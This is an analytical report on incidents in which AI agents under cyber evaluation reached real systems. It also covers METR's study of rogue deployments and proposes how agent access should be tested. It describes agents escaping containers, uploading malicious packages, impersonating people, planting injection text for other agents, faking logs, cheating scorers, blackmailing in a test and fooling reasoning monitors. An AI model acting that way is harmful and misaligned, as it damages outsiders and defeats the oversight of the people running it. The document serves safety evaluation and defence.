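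That day, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company, cut off outside connections from the research containers, and later removed the package service from that environment. OpenAI has since begun to redesign its network and access controls more widely.

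By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. Two days later, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, it found one more version from the same family still running with little traffic and shut it down.

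## Cyber tests whose agents could reach the internet

OpenAI's agents had to break out of their containers before they could attack Hugging Face. In two other groups of cyber tests, agents reached outsiders more easily because the connection to the internet was open. AISI had left it open deliberately, as its *Incident Report* (2026) explains. Anthropic had believed that its test machines had no connection, and it disclosed the mistake in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

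| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access in the plan | Open | None |
| Internet access in the runs | Open | Open, through a configuration mistake |
| What the testers told the agents | Nothing about what was off limits on the internet | That they were in a simulation without internet access |
| How the testers found out | An alert about unusual traffic, about three days after the activity began | A search of old transcripts, months after the earliest attack |

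### An open connection by design

AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. Each agent worked in a virtual machine that separated it from the institute's other systems, but it had internet access so that it could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI switched off the AI companies' hacking filters, as OpenAI had in its own tests. It set no rules for the agents' conduct on the internet, because it wasn't clear at the time that models with safety training needed them.

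In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and chose an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of its task. It proposed a change containing malicious code and invented people to vouch for it. According to the technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, the agent also emailed the project's maintainers under false names and planted instructions meant to hijack other people's coding agents. SC Media reports that when an outside user warned the maintainer about the malware, the agent used a second account to discredit him.

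The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says that in several cases the attack nearly succeeded, and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, stopped it.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the missing filters. Those conditions made the attacks possible but don't fully explain them. Mythos 5 carried out such attacks in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models never did in their 44 runs under the same conditions. Some of those five may have been less capable.

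The nine Mythos 5 runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these accounts, so they began with more than AISI had given them.

AISI's security team noticed the activity through general security monitoring on 28 July, because an agent had used Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. An agent that had used only ordinary web connections might have gone unnoticed for longer.

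AISI has since started adding to its ranges the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which was previously allowed by default. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a run and is searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### An open connection by mistake

Anthropic's incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises against fictional companies. Anthropic says the environments were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between it and Irregular, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the access was unintentional. As in AISI's tests, the models ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public products.

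Three models broke into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller account of these incidents in a follow-up assessment in September.

Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company whose name was nearly the same as a real company's. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. Then it found the real company's website, broke in, downloaded users' records and deleted an account. It also attacked the real company in three other runs.

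Mythos 5 read that someone at its fictional target regularly installed a software package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. The model uploaded a malicious package under that name. PyPI removed it within about an hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One of those systems, a security company's malware scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database.

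The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It then scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into systems unrelated to the test. It stopped after recognizing the name of a real company.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it took over an outsider's machine.

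Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure about Hugging Face. It stopped its cyber tests that day, identified the first three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July. The two organizations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the attacks. OpenAI then reported that the misconfiguration at Irregular had given OpenAI's models internet access too. According to a passage that Willison quotes, one of these models attacked a real website whose address matched the name of the test's fictional target.

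Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added a monitor that blocks attempts to probe or leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced filters must now verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and monitor each run as it happens.

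### Checking the position an agent really has

For months, agents in Irregular's environments could reach the internet, contrary to the test plan, and neither company noticed. This harmed outsiders and made the results less useful as measurements. A capture-the-flag score should show what a model can do with the tools and targets in the exercise. An agent with a live connection might download better tools, which could raise its score, or spend hours attacking the wrong company, which could lower it. Either way, the score would reflect a different starting position from the one the evaluators intended.

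The simplest check is to try to open an outside website from the agent's machine before the run begins. That would have revealed the problem in the Opus 4.7 test, where the agent's container had direct internet access. It might well have missed the others, because Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the task, and the research model routed its traffic through the machines it was attacking. Evaluators therefore have to check the connections of every machine and account the agent starts with or could take over.

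One of Anthropic's new practices resembles an assumed-breach test of the test environment. Before an evaluation, testers instruct the model to try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access, and to stop and report if it succeeds.

A solvability check made only at the start of a run can also go out of date. The research model's target was working when the run began and disappeared a day later, and the early Opus 4.6 disabled its own target. Both tasks might have passed an initial check. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for conditions to change.

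The network access matched AISI's plan, but some agents still started from a position that AISI hadn't intended. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. Such mistakes can't explain all of the attacks, because in some runs agents went out of bounds even with the instructions they needed. AISI now plans to check that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route.

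Monitoring during a run works better if it doesn't depend on the agent's own account of events. Anthropic found that a new set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted the argument. A log of network connections would have shown the traffic to PyPI regardless of that argument.

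The affected runs were also hard to identify afterwards. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which it believed a model could have gained internet access, and found six that had led to attacks. That search left out the group of runs containing the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as severe. The first search's rate of about 1 in 23,500 isn't comparable with AISI's 10 in 122, because every AISI run had open internet access, whereas Anthropic's total counts runs in which access merely seemed possible.

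Organizations can make the same mistake about agents they have deployed if their written access rules differ from the agents' actual permissions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies give independent assessors the same access as an employee, partly so that the assessors can examine the restrictions on internal agents and check whether the agents can bypass them.

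The wording of a boundary also matters when the configuration is wrong. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the new instruction still applies, whereas an agent that trusts the old, now false, statement may conclude that anything it can reach is part of the simulation.

### Does a belief in a simulation excuse the agent?

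Anthropic gave roughly that explanation in July. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own aims or conduct. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. If so, the attacks are weak evidence of how the same models would behave at work, where the customers and colleagues are real and nobody has told the models to break into anything.

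Some of Anthropic's later experiments support this view. Researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw and recorded what they did next. When the output included an explicit statement that a machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded its package by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

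Opus 4.7 had recognized the company was real but assumed the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. It interacted with the company's site in about 69 per cent of unedited replays. The rate fell to about 23 per cent when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator prohibited access.

The research model also behaved better when researchers told it that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. It then ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This is the closest available test of the remedy that might have helped OpenAI's agents.

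By September, however, Anthropic had largely withdrawn its first explanation. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs as evidence of what they actually believed. The company now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and that they were reckless about the harm they might do.

The case for this is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the attack on its own, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of it probably came from real systems. During the attack, the model clearly identified new evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

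More realistic evidence also affected Mythos 5's statements much more than its actions. When the model was about to commit to the malicious package, such evidence raised the share of replays with statements that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which the model went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent.

On this second reading, the belief in a simulation was partly a justification for carrying on, and an agent at work could find a different justification. For example, an invoice agent might decide that a folder must be meant for it because its account can open it. Opus 4.7 reasoned similarly when it treated the real company as a permitted target because it could reach the site and the name matched. The AISI agent may have reasoned this way too. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely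 real", yet it seems to have treated the developers there as part of the test. AISI says the evidence on what the agent believed is mixed.

The second reading fits Mythos 5 better than the first, but the replays have limits. Each one started partway through a transcript, so the model may partly have been continuing what it was already doing. AI models simulated some of the responses and graded the results. All the agents had also been told to hack something. The rates therefore can't predict how often an office agent would attack anyone.

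Boundaries became less effective over a long task, and this finding is more likely to carry over to internal deployment. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in only 40 per cent if three turns of its own work followed the reminder. If a company states its rules only at the start of a day's work, they may have little effect by the afternoon.

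The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign, also looks less dependable now. In replays from the point where it had recognized the real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 per cent of the time, but if it tended to repeat an earlier decision to continue, it might never stop.

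Newer models did better when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right. The test could therefore give the same score to a model that can tell a simulation from a real network and to one that calls every network a simulation, although only the first would be safe to connect to a real network.

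## What access organizations give their AI agents

In the tests so far, evaluators chose the agent's starting position: an attack machine on a practice network, a researcher's account, a mailbox or an isolated container. The results apply to deployed agents only to the extent that organizations give their agents similar access. The most detailed evidence about that access comes from four AI companies that let outsiders study how they use their unreleased models.

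### A study of four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with that company on what could be made public. It then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. METR studied each company as a whole rather than one model, so it can repeat the exercise on a schedule instead of waiting for a product launch.

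METR examined whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running on its own without anyone's knowledge or approval. It sorted its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed, given the safeguards). In the formula for an agent in an insider position, motive is the probability of an attempt, and means and opportunity together determine the probability that an attempt succeeds.

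METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. However, they could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down, according to the report.

The evidence on motive includes 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions, deceived people or both. On the hardest evaluation tasks, 16 per cent of successful runs involved cheating, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a summary of the report by the advocacy group Secure AI Now. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a supplied password to get help from an older model, but the account had run out of credit. Opus noted that the scorer checked only the output,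 searched the web for a free AI model and used that instead. An agent that runs short of computing power at work might likewise start an unauthorized job just to finish its task. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

When progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they did much worse when they had to use judgement. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible, and in four runs it made nothing. Starting an unauthorized job is mostly a technical task, but keeping it hidden also takes judgement. The agent would have to keep its credentials working and set up backup copies, and the cloud logs, billing records and command histories would all have to be consistent with one another.

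That upper limit is probably more out of date than the rest of the report, because it depended on the weaknesses of models from early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. The permissions a company gives its agents don't change just because its models improve, so the evidence about access may be less out of date.

METR acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn from the study without the public learning of it, and that companies could remove or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR disclosed these edits only where it thought they were highly relevant to the conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. The report is therefore more useful for learning what all four companies have in common than for finding out which gives its agents the most access.

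### Whose rights the agent has

In *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings*, Meyers (2026), who heads a US law firm, reports that METR judged that agents typically ran with permissions similar to those of whoever launched them. He adds that METR saw none of the four companies impose strict, universal limits on agents' permissions or require a human to review their actions. One company, which he doesn't name, gave its agents separate logins with tailored limits.

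Suppose the receptionist and the technician in the small office network each ask an agent to tidy up a manual. The two agents have the same model, instructions and task, but each inherits its user's access. The receptionist's agent can open the receptionist's files, while the technician's agent can log in to every machine in the firm, including the payroll server. Neither agent needs any of this access to edit a manual. If the firm created a separate login for manual-editing agents, both would start from the same narrow position, and the firm could tell from its logs whether a person or an agent had opened a file.

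When agents inherit the access of the employees who use them, the researcher's account in AISI's exercise is one of the more realistic starting positions in any of the tests. A company also can't describe its agents' access with a single list, because each kind of employee gives an agent a different starting position. Engineers and researchers have the widest access and probably use agents most. Secure AI Now quotes Google as telling METR that staff used AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code".

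### What agents can start without approval

An agent's rights determine which actions the system will accept. A separate setting controls whether the agent has to ask before it acts. Coding agents can pause and show the user each command before running it, but users can turn this off, in what 80,000 Hours calls "YOLO" mode. Turning it off doesn't change the agent's rights, but it means the user can no longer catch a bad command before it runs.

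At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent three weeks working out how a hostile agent might start a rogue deployment. According to 80,000 Hours, he found that agents can usually use an employee's normal tools, including ways to start jobs in the cloud. An agent could have used the standard method for setting up long-running jobs to start a small, unmonitored system that could run one copy of an existing frontier model, without stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw. Anthropic was fixing such problems as the researcher found them.

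An agent could generally use about as much computing power as the employee who launched it. The employee's computing allowance therefore also limits the size of a rogue deployment, but only if somebody checks how much the employee's account is using. Charnock and colleagues note that METR found the companies varied in how thoroughly they tracked this usage.

The companies protect some assets more strictly. The most valuable are model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two users to approve access to the weights. An agent with one employee's rights would therefore have to persuade someone else, "or something else", as 80,000 Hours adds. If a second employee's agent could give the approval, two agents might satisfy the rule with no person involved. The agents that attacked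 Hugging Face readily sought permission from one another, so the rule is much stronger if the second approval has to come from a person and not just another account.

This table combines what Charnock and colleagues report about containment with what 80,000 Hours reports about weights.

| Company | Containment of agents | Second approval for model weights (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sandboxes and lists of permitted websites, though only some agents run in a sandbox | Yes |
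| OpenAI | Isolation required for workloads that run untrusted code or code written by a model | Yes |
| Google | Rules that allow an action, block it or ask the user to confirm it | Planned, but possibly not yet in place |
| Meta | Sandboxes, at least for some tests | None known |

The table is a poor basis for ranking the companies, because most of the entries on containment come from the companies' own descriptions of their policies. OpenAI published its isolation rule after the Hugging Face incident. Google described its rules in 2025 as a general approach to agents, so those rules may not cover every agent its staff use. "None known" for Meta means only that nobody outside the company had heard of such a protection. The entries don't contradict METR's finding that no company had strict, universal limits, because a company can restrict some agents tightly and give others all of their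 users' access.

Charnock and colleagues cite an August 2026 NPR report that one of Meta's models had reached the internet through a misconfigured sandbox during cybersecurity testing and compromised another company's systems. Meta was at least the third AI company to disclose or face reports of such an escape within about a month.

### Ordinary companies

There is less evidence about access outside the AI companies. Meyers reports that in a METR survey of people who work with frontier agents, about 40 per cent said they let agents run any command for low-stakes work. 80,000 Hours says that most people who use agents in tech companies let them act without asking, but gives no figure. Both may be true, since the survey did not sample tech workers in general, but the survey is firmer evidence.

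The 40 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because "low-stakes" describes the task, while the damage an agent can do depends on its access. An agent renaming holiday photos on the technician's laptop can still reach the payroll server if it has the technician's rights and can run any command. Respondents may have meant that they use a separate machine for such work, which would be much safer, but the figure doesn't distinguish the two.

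One experiment shows what can go wrong with permissions that a business grants on purpose. Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in San Francisco and gave it $100,000 to start. The agent bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers meant for the staff bathroom, then offered them for sale in the shop. It also bought far too many candles, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days in a row. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent exceeded its permissions. Its job required ordering stock and scheduling staff, so narrower access in the usual sense wouldn't have prevented the mistakes, but a spending limit or a second approval for large orders might have.

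Meyers argues that METR's main reassurance, that agents couldn't sustain a rogue deployment, offers ordinary companies little comfort because an agent can do harm without sustaining one. In one of his scenarios, an agent can't reconcile a discrepancy in a financial report, so it quietly changes an input and submits the report as accurate. It finishes within the hour and has only that change to hide from an investigation. In another, an agent spends a week setting up a new supplier and fakes a compliance check on the first day. Every later approval depends on the fake check, which gives the agent a reason to keep concealing it.

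Both scenarios are invented, and Meyers goes further than METR when he writes that agents are held back only by a lack of competence, not of willingness. METR selected its incidents because something had gone wrong in them, and much of its evidence on motive came from very hard tasks. But Meyers is right on the narrower point that a company running agents in its accounts department should worry about single actions that the agents' permissions already allow. METR's upper limit concerns something much larger. An agent that inherits a finance manager's access can change the input as easily as the manager can, which makes such actions more likely to be possible.

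### Assessors with an employee's access

Most of the evidence about permissions inside AI companies comes from the companies' own answers. Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI governance research organization GovAI, propose checking those answers through embedded assessments. Outside evaluators would work in a company's offices with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors or senior safety researchers. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and food inspectors already work on site in a similar way.

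To assess permissions, the evaluators would run what amounts to an assumed-breach test from the real starting positions inside the company. They would compare what each agent can reach with what its task requires, review how staff request and approve increases in access, and try to obtain computing power or credentials that nobody had given the agent. They could also instruct capable models to escape from the sandboxes the company uses every day. Another test would start from a compromised supporting service, such as a package service, to see whether the agent could reach the internet or other internal networks from there. Finally, they would measure how long a successful escape went unnoticed.

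The main argument for testing inside the company is that its systems keep changing. Developers continually fine-tune models and give agents new tools and permissions, so a copy built for remote testers would soon be out of date, and the testers would have trouble checking that it was ever accurate. Embedded evaluators can also ask the engineers why an exception exists and compare the answer with the logs. Using company devices in company offices can be more secure than remote access, which may require the company to send credentials over the internet. If something goes wrong, evaluators who already know the systems and have signed the contracts can begin investigating sooner.

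Companies have three main worries:

- **Trade secrets.** An evaluator might overhear a conversation or see a system outside the assessment, and later join a competitor. Sandbox configurations and network rules are especially sensitive because an attacker could use them.
- **Bad publicity and legal trouble.** An assessment may contradict a company's public assurances, and a court can order the release of what it found. In the United States, a court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.
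- **Cost.** Engineers, lawyers and security staff would have to support the evaluators, and few organizations are qualified to do the work.

Charnock and colleagues would address the first worry partly by limiting evaluators to the access they need, logging what they do and making them wait before joining a competitor. These are familiar precautions against insiders, and evaluators become insiders when they get a laptop and a login. But a narrow account may keep them from finding problems that nobody thought to include in the scope. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that the company grant any further access the evaluators request or give them a specific reason for refusing.

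The second worry is harder to remove, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company wouldn't be worth much. Charnock and colleagues accept this, and add that voluntary assessments expose participating companies to legal risks that others avoid. One protection they mention is a clause allowing a company to withdraw before publication. METR's study had a similar option, which METR listed among the reasons the study did not provide robust accountability. If companies can withdraw after seeing bad results, the published assessments will make the industry look better than it is.

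Neither of the first two embedded assessments tested permissions in this way. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. METR and Redwood Research then investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, where they couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues know of no one who has tried an embedded assessment of permissions and credentials, and say it is unclear how one would work in practice. They recommend that assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, because a snapshot of a company's agents quickly goes out of date.

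### Inside Anthropic since October

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team has six members, who have company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms. The team's access to internal tools roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow, preset categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction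 was justified.

These terms limit redactions more than those of the spring study, which let companies remove any non-public information about themselves. It is less certain how much evidence the public will see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it, a wider right than the one announced three weeks earlier. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster.

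That assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so it isn't an update on what agents can access. A report on permissions might face similar redactions for a different reason, since a list of what each agent can reach would help attackers. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company study in late 2026, but does not appear to have published a second Frontier Risk Report by early December. The most recent comparison of agents' permissions across the four companies therefore covers February and March, before the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to start redesigning its access controls.

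## Which starting conditions a test should use

Agents inherit different access from different employees, so testers have no standard starting position and must choose one. The cases so far differ in almost every condition that could affect the result. In the table below, "defenders" are people or software that could notice the agent and stop it, and "safeguards" are the training and filters that normally limit the model. The table omits the university study because that study's overall ranking mixes external and internal findings.

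| Case | Account and rights | Network reach | Knowledge given | Instruction | Agents and shared services | Defenders | Safeguards | What agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAD practice network | Administrator of an attack machine, no company account | Whole practice network | Addresses, possible usernames, advice on tools | Attack | One at a time | Security software only | No refusals seen | At least one domain in every 2026 run |
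| The Last Ones | Network access, apparently no company account | Four separate subnets | Not published | Attack | One at a time | None | Filters off | All 32 steps, in up to 6 of 10 attempts |
| AISI's research platform | Researcher's shell account | Staging copy of the platform | Not published | Attack | Shared cloud platform | Alerts, no reported response | Not published | Other users' data |
| Email agent, 2025 | Mailbox, with the right to send | Company email | A planned shutdown and an affair | Ordinary work | One | None | Normal training | Blackmail, in up to 96% of runs |
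| AuthorizationBench | User's own workspace | Sandbox | The user's request | Ordinary work | One | None | Normal training | Forbidden actions in 19.2% of runs |
| Hugging Face attack | Minimal rights to install software | Package service that could reach the internet | The one weakness to use | Attack a practice target | About 1,200 in contact through the service | Alerts, slow response | Filters off | Administrator rights at Hugging Face |
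| AISI's open-internet runs | Virtual machine | Open internet | No rules for conduct online | Attack a practice network | Some reused earlier agents' accounts | General monitoring | Filters off | 19 actions against outsiders |
| Irregular's environments | Test machine | Open internet, by mistake | A false statement that there was no internet | Attack a practice target | One per run | None during the runs | Filters off | Outsiders' systems in 7 runs |

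### What the comparison can explain

The agents' rights and network reach explain what they could do much better than how often they misused their access. When AISI gave seven models the same open connection, five never attacked an outsider.

Most of the other differences are confounded, because several conditions changed together and nobody can tell which one mattered. Whenever agents attacked outsiders, testers had both told them to hack something and switched off the filters. The Hugging Face attack also involved impossible tasks, very large budgets and a model trained to work with other agents.

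Experiments that change one condition at a time are more useful. When Anthropic replayed Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, it added a domain registration record showing that the business had existed for years. The model interacted with the company's site in about 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 per cent without the record. Notices forbidding access had a large effect, so this model responded to information about permission but hardly at all to evidence that the target was real.

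In one of Anthropic's simulations, models were given ordinary tasks in software engineering, data engineering and server management that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 59 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. So some models will try to cross a boundary without being told to attack, at least when they can't finish the task otherwise.

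The second simulation recreated parts of the Hugging Face attack, including a package service and a message board on which earlier agents had left instructions. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to game its scores did so in 38 per cent of runs. The production models' results don't rule out a group effect, because old notes put less pressure on an agent than hundreds of active agents would.

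None of the cases changed only the defenders, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests how much defenders could matter. OpenAI's model had an average success rate of 100 per cent in simulated network attacks but 52 per cent on evasion tasks, and it didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Reporting only the first figure would mislead an organization with good defences.

Results for the same model can seem to contradict each other. OpenAI reports that, across its alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people install. Both findings can be right if the agents started from different positions, and readers need a full description of each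 position to work out why the findings differ.

### What a test report should state

The specification below covers the conditions that mattered in the cases, or that nobody could rule out afterwards. Its entries describe an imaginary test of the invoice agent.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | Exact model version, tools and full system prompt |
| Account and rights | Own account; reads invoices, writes to the ledger, sends email; testers listed every file it could open |
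| Network reach | File server and mail server; attempts to open outside websites failed from both servers and from the agent's machine |
| Knowledge | Supplier list and staff handbook, no map of the network |
| Instruction | Full text, including what is off limits and how to report a task that can't be finished |
| Task | Solvable by permitted means, checked before and after the run |
| Budget | Two million tokens or eight hours |
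| Other agents | 40 copies at once, all able to write to the file server |
| Leftovers | Network rebuilt and agent's memory cleared before each run |
| Defenders | Alerts on; two staff who didn't know about the test could respond |
| Safeguards | Same filters and approval rules as in daily use |
| Records | Logs on a machine the agent can't reach |
| Scoring | Forbidden actions listed in advance; every run counted, including failed ones |

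The full list is an inference from the cases, but parts of it match published proposals. RAND wants tests to include active defenders, AISI plans to check that tasks are solvable, and Charnock and colleagues want assessors to compare agents' permissions with what their tasks require.

Testers could easily overlook what earlier sessions leave behind. If the agent has a long-term memory, rebuilding the network doesn't restore the starting position, because an attacker's document that the agent read weeks earlier may still influence it. Chu surveyed 116 papers on agent security published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. Testers who want to measure such threats will have to design the sequence of sessions themselves.

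Logs need protection because agents may tamper with them. In the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined, in which agents had faked the record of a command or its output. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the researchers can't rule out subtler ones. If the only record of a test comes from inside the agent's container, a clean log is weak evidence that the agent behaved well.

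### Three positions to test

An organization can control its agents' access more directly than most other conditions, so it should vary access first, keeping the rest of the specification fixed. The cases suggest three starting positions.

A test can start from the access the agent has now. Testers copy the agent's real account, tools and connections and add nothing. The sandbox tests that Charnock and colleagues propose start this way. If the agent reaches the asset, the company has an attack path that requires no further mistake. Where agents inherit their users' rights, testers need to repeat the test for each type of user.

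Another starting position is **that access plus one leaked credential**, which is an inference from the cases. CISA's red team found a working password in a plain text file, and OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset. Charnock and colleagues note that leaked keys can stay valid for months. Agents may also use an exposed credential when their task doesn't involve hacking. OpenAI reports that on 13 May an agent in a training run used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed token to look for a missing file it needed.

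The choice of credential can decide the result, so testers should set a rule for choosing it before the test. They could search everything the agent's account can read, list the credentials that still work, and run the test once with a typical one and once with the most powerful. If they find none, they could supply one that an employee might plausibly leave behind, such as the technician's password.

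One suitable starting condition is **administrator access to one shared service**. This goes slightly further than the compromised supporting service that Charnock and colleagues propose, and is based on what agents achieved at OpenAI. OpenAI now designs its research network on the assumption that any single workload, service or machine may be compromised. A test from this position would check whether such a design works.

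A shared service is dangerous because other machines trust it. On 9 July, an agent at OpenAI exploited a flaw in how the package service stored container images (packaged programs ready to run). The service fetched an image that the agent controlled and saved it under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the agent's version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. An agent with administrator rights might have made the same substitution without a flaw to exploit.

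The three results are conditional, and an organization can combine them only by estimating how often an agent would be in each position:

P(reach the asset | attempt) = sum over positions of P(position | attempt) × P(reach the asset | position and attempt)

As an invented example, suppose that the agent has only its own access in 90 per cent of attempts, also has a leaked credential in 9 per cent, and controls a shared service in 1 per cent. If the success rates are 5, 40 and 90 per cent respectively, the overall rate is 4.5 + 3.6 + 0.9 = 9 per cent. Leaked credentials account for two-fifths of the successes but only 9 per cent of the attempts. A test can measure the success rates, but the organization has to estimate the frequencies from its own records of leaks and compromises, and the estimates will be rough.

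### Two tests from the same position

Testers should run both a capability test and a propensity test from each position. This recommendation is also an inference, though OpenAI makes a related distinction when it says Astra needs safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model itself. Under test, Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. That ability matters for both threats, but the result doesn't show how often the model would use it unprompted.

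Each result changes the meaning of the other:

| | Reaches the asset when told to | Fails when told to |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts it during ordinary work** | Both factors are above zero, and the danger is immediate | Access controls stopped this model, but a stronger one might get through |
| **Makes no attempt during ordinary work** | Only the model's behaviour protects the asset, and a new version may behave differently | The agent may have been unwilling, or may have seen no way to try |

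Capability and propensity tests need the same starting position because agents respond to the opportunities they find. If the capability test includes the technician's password and the propensity test doesn't, good behavior in the propensity test doesn't show whether the agent would have used the password. In its Hugging Face simulation, Anthropic instead made the exploits simple so that a lack of skill would not hide a willingness to attack. That works too, but if a server is too easy to break into, the model may suspect that it is being tested.

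The propensity test should include at least two versions of the task. In one, the agent can finish by permitted means. In the other, something it needs disappears partway through, and the instructions include a way to report the problem and stop. Broken and impossible tasks played a part in most of the incidents with outside victims, so a test with only solvable tasks would miss a condition that seems to matter a lot.

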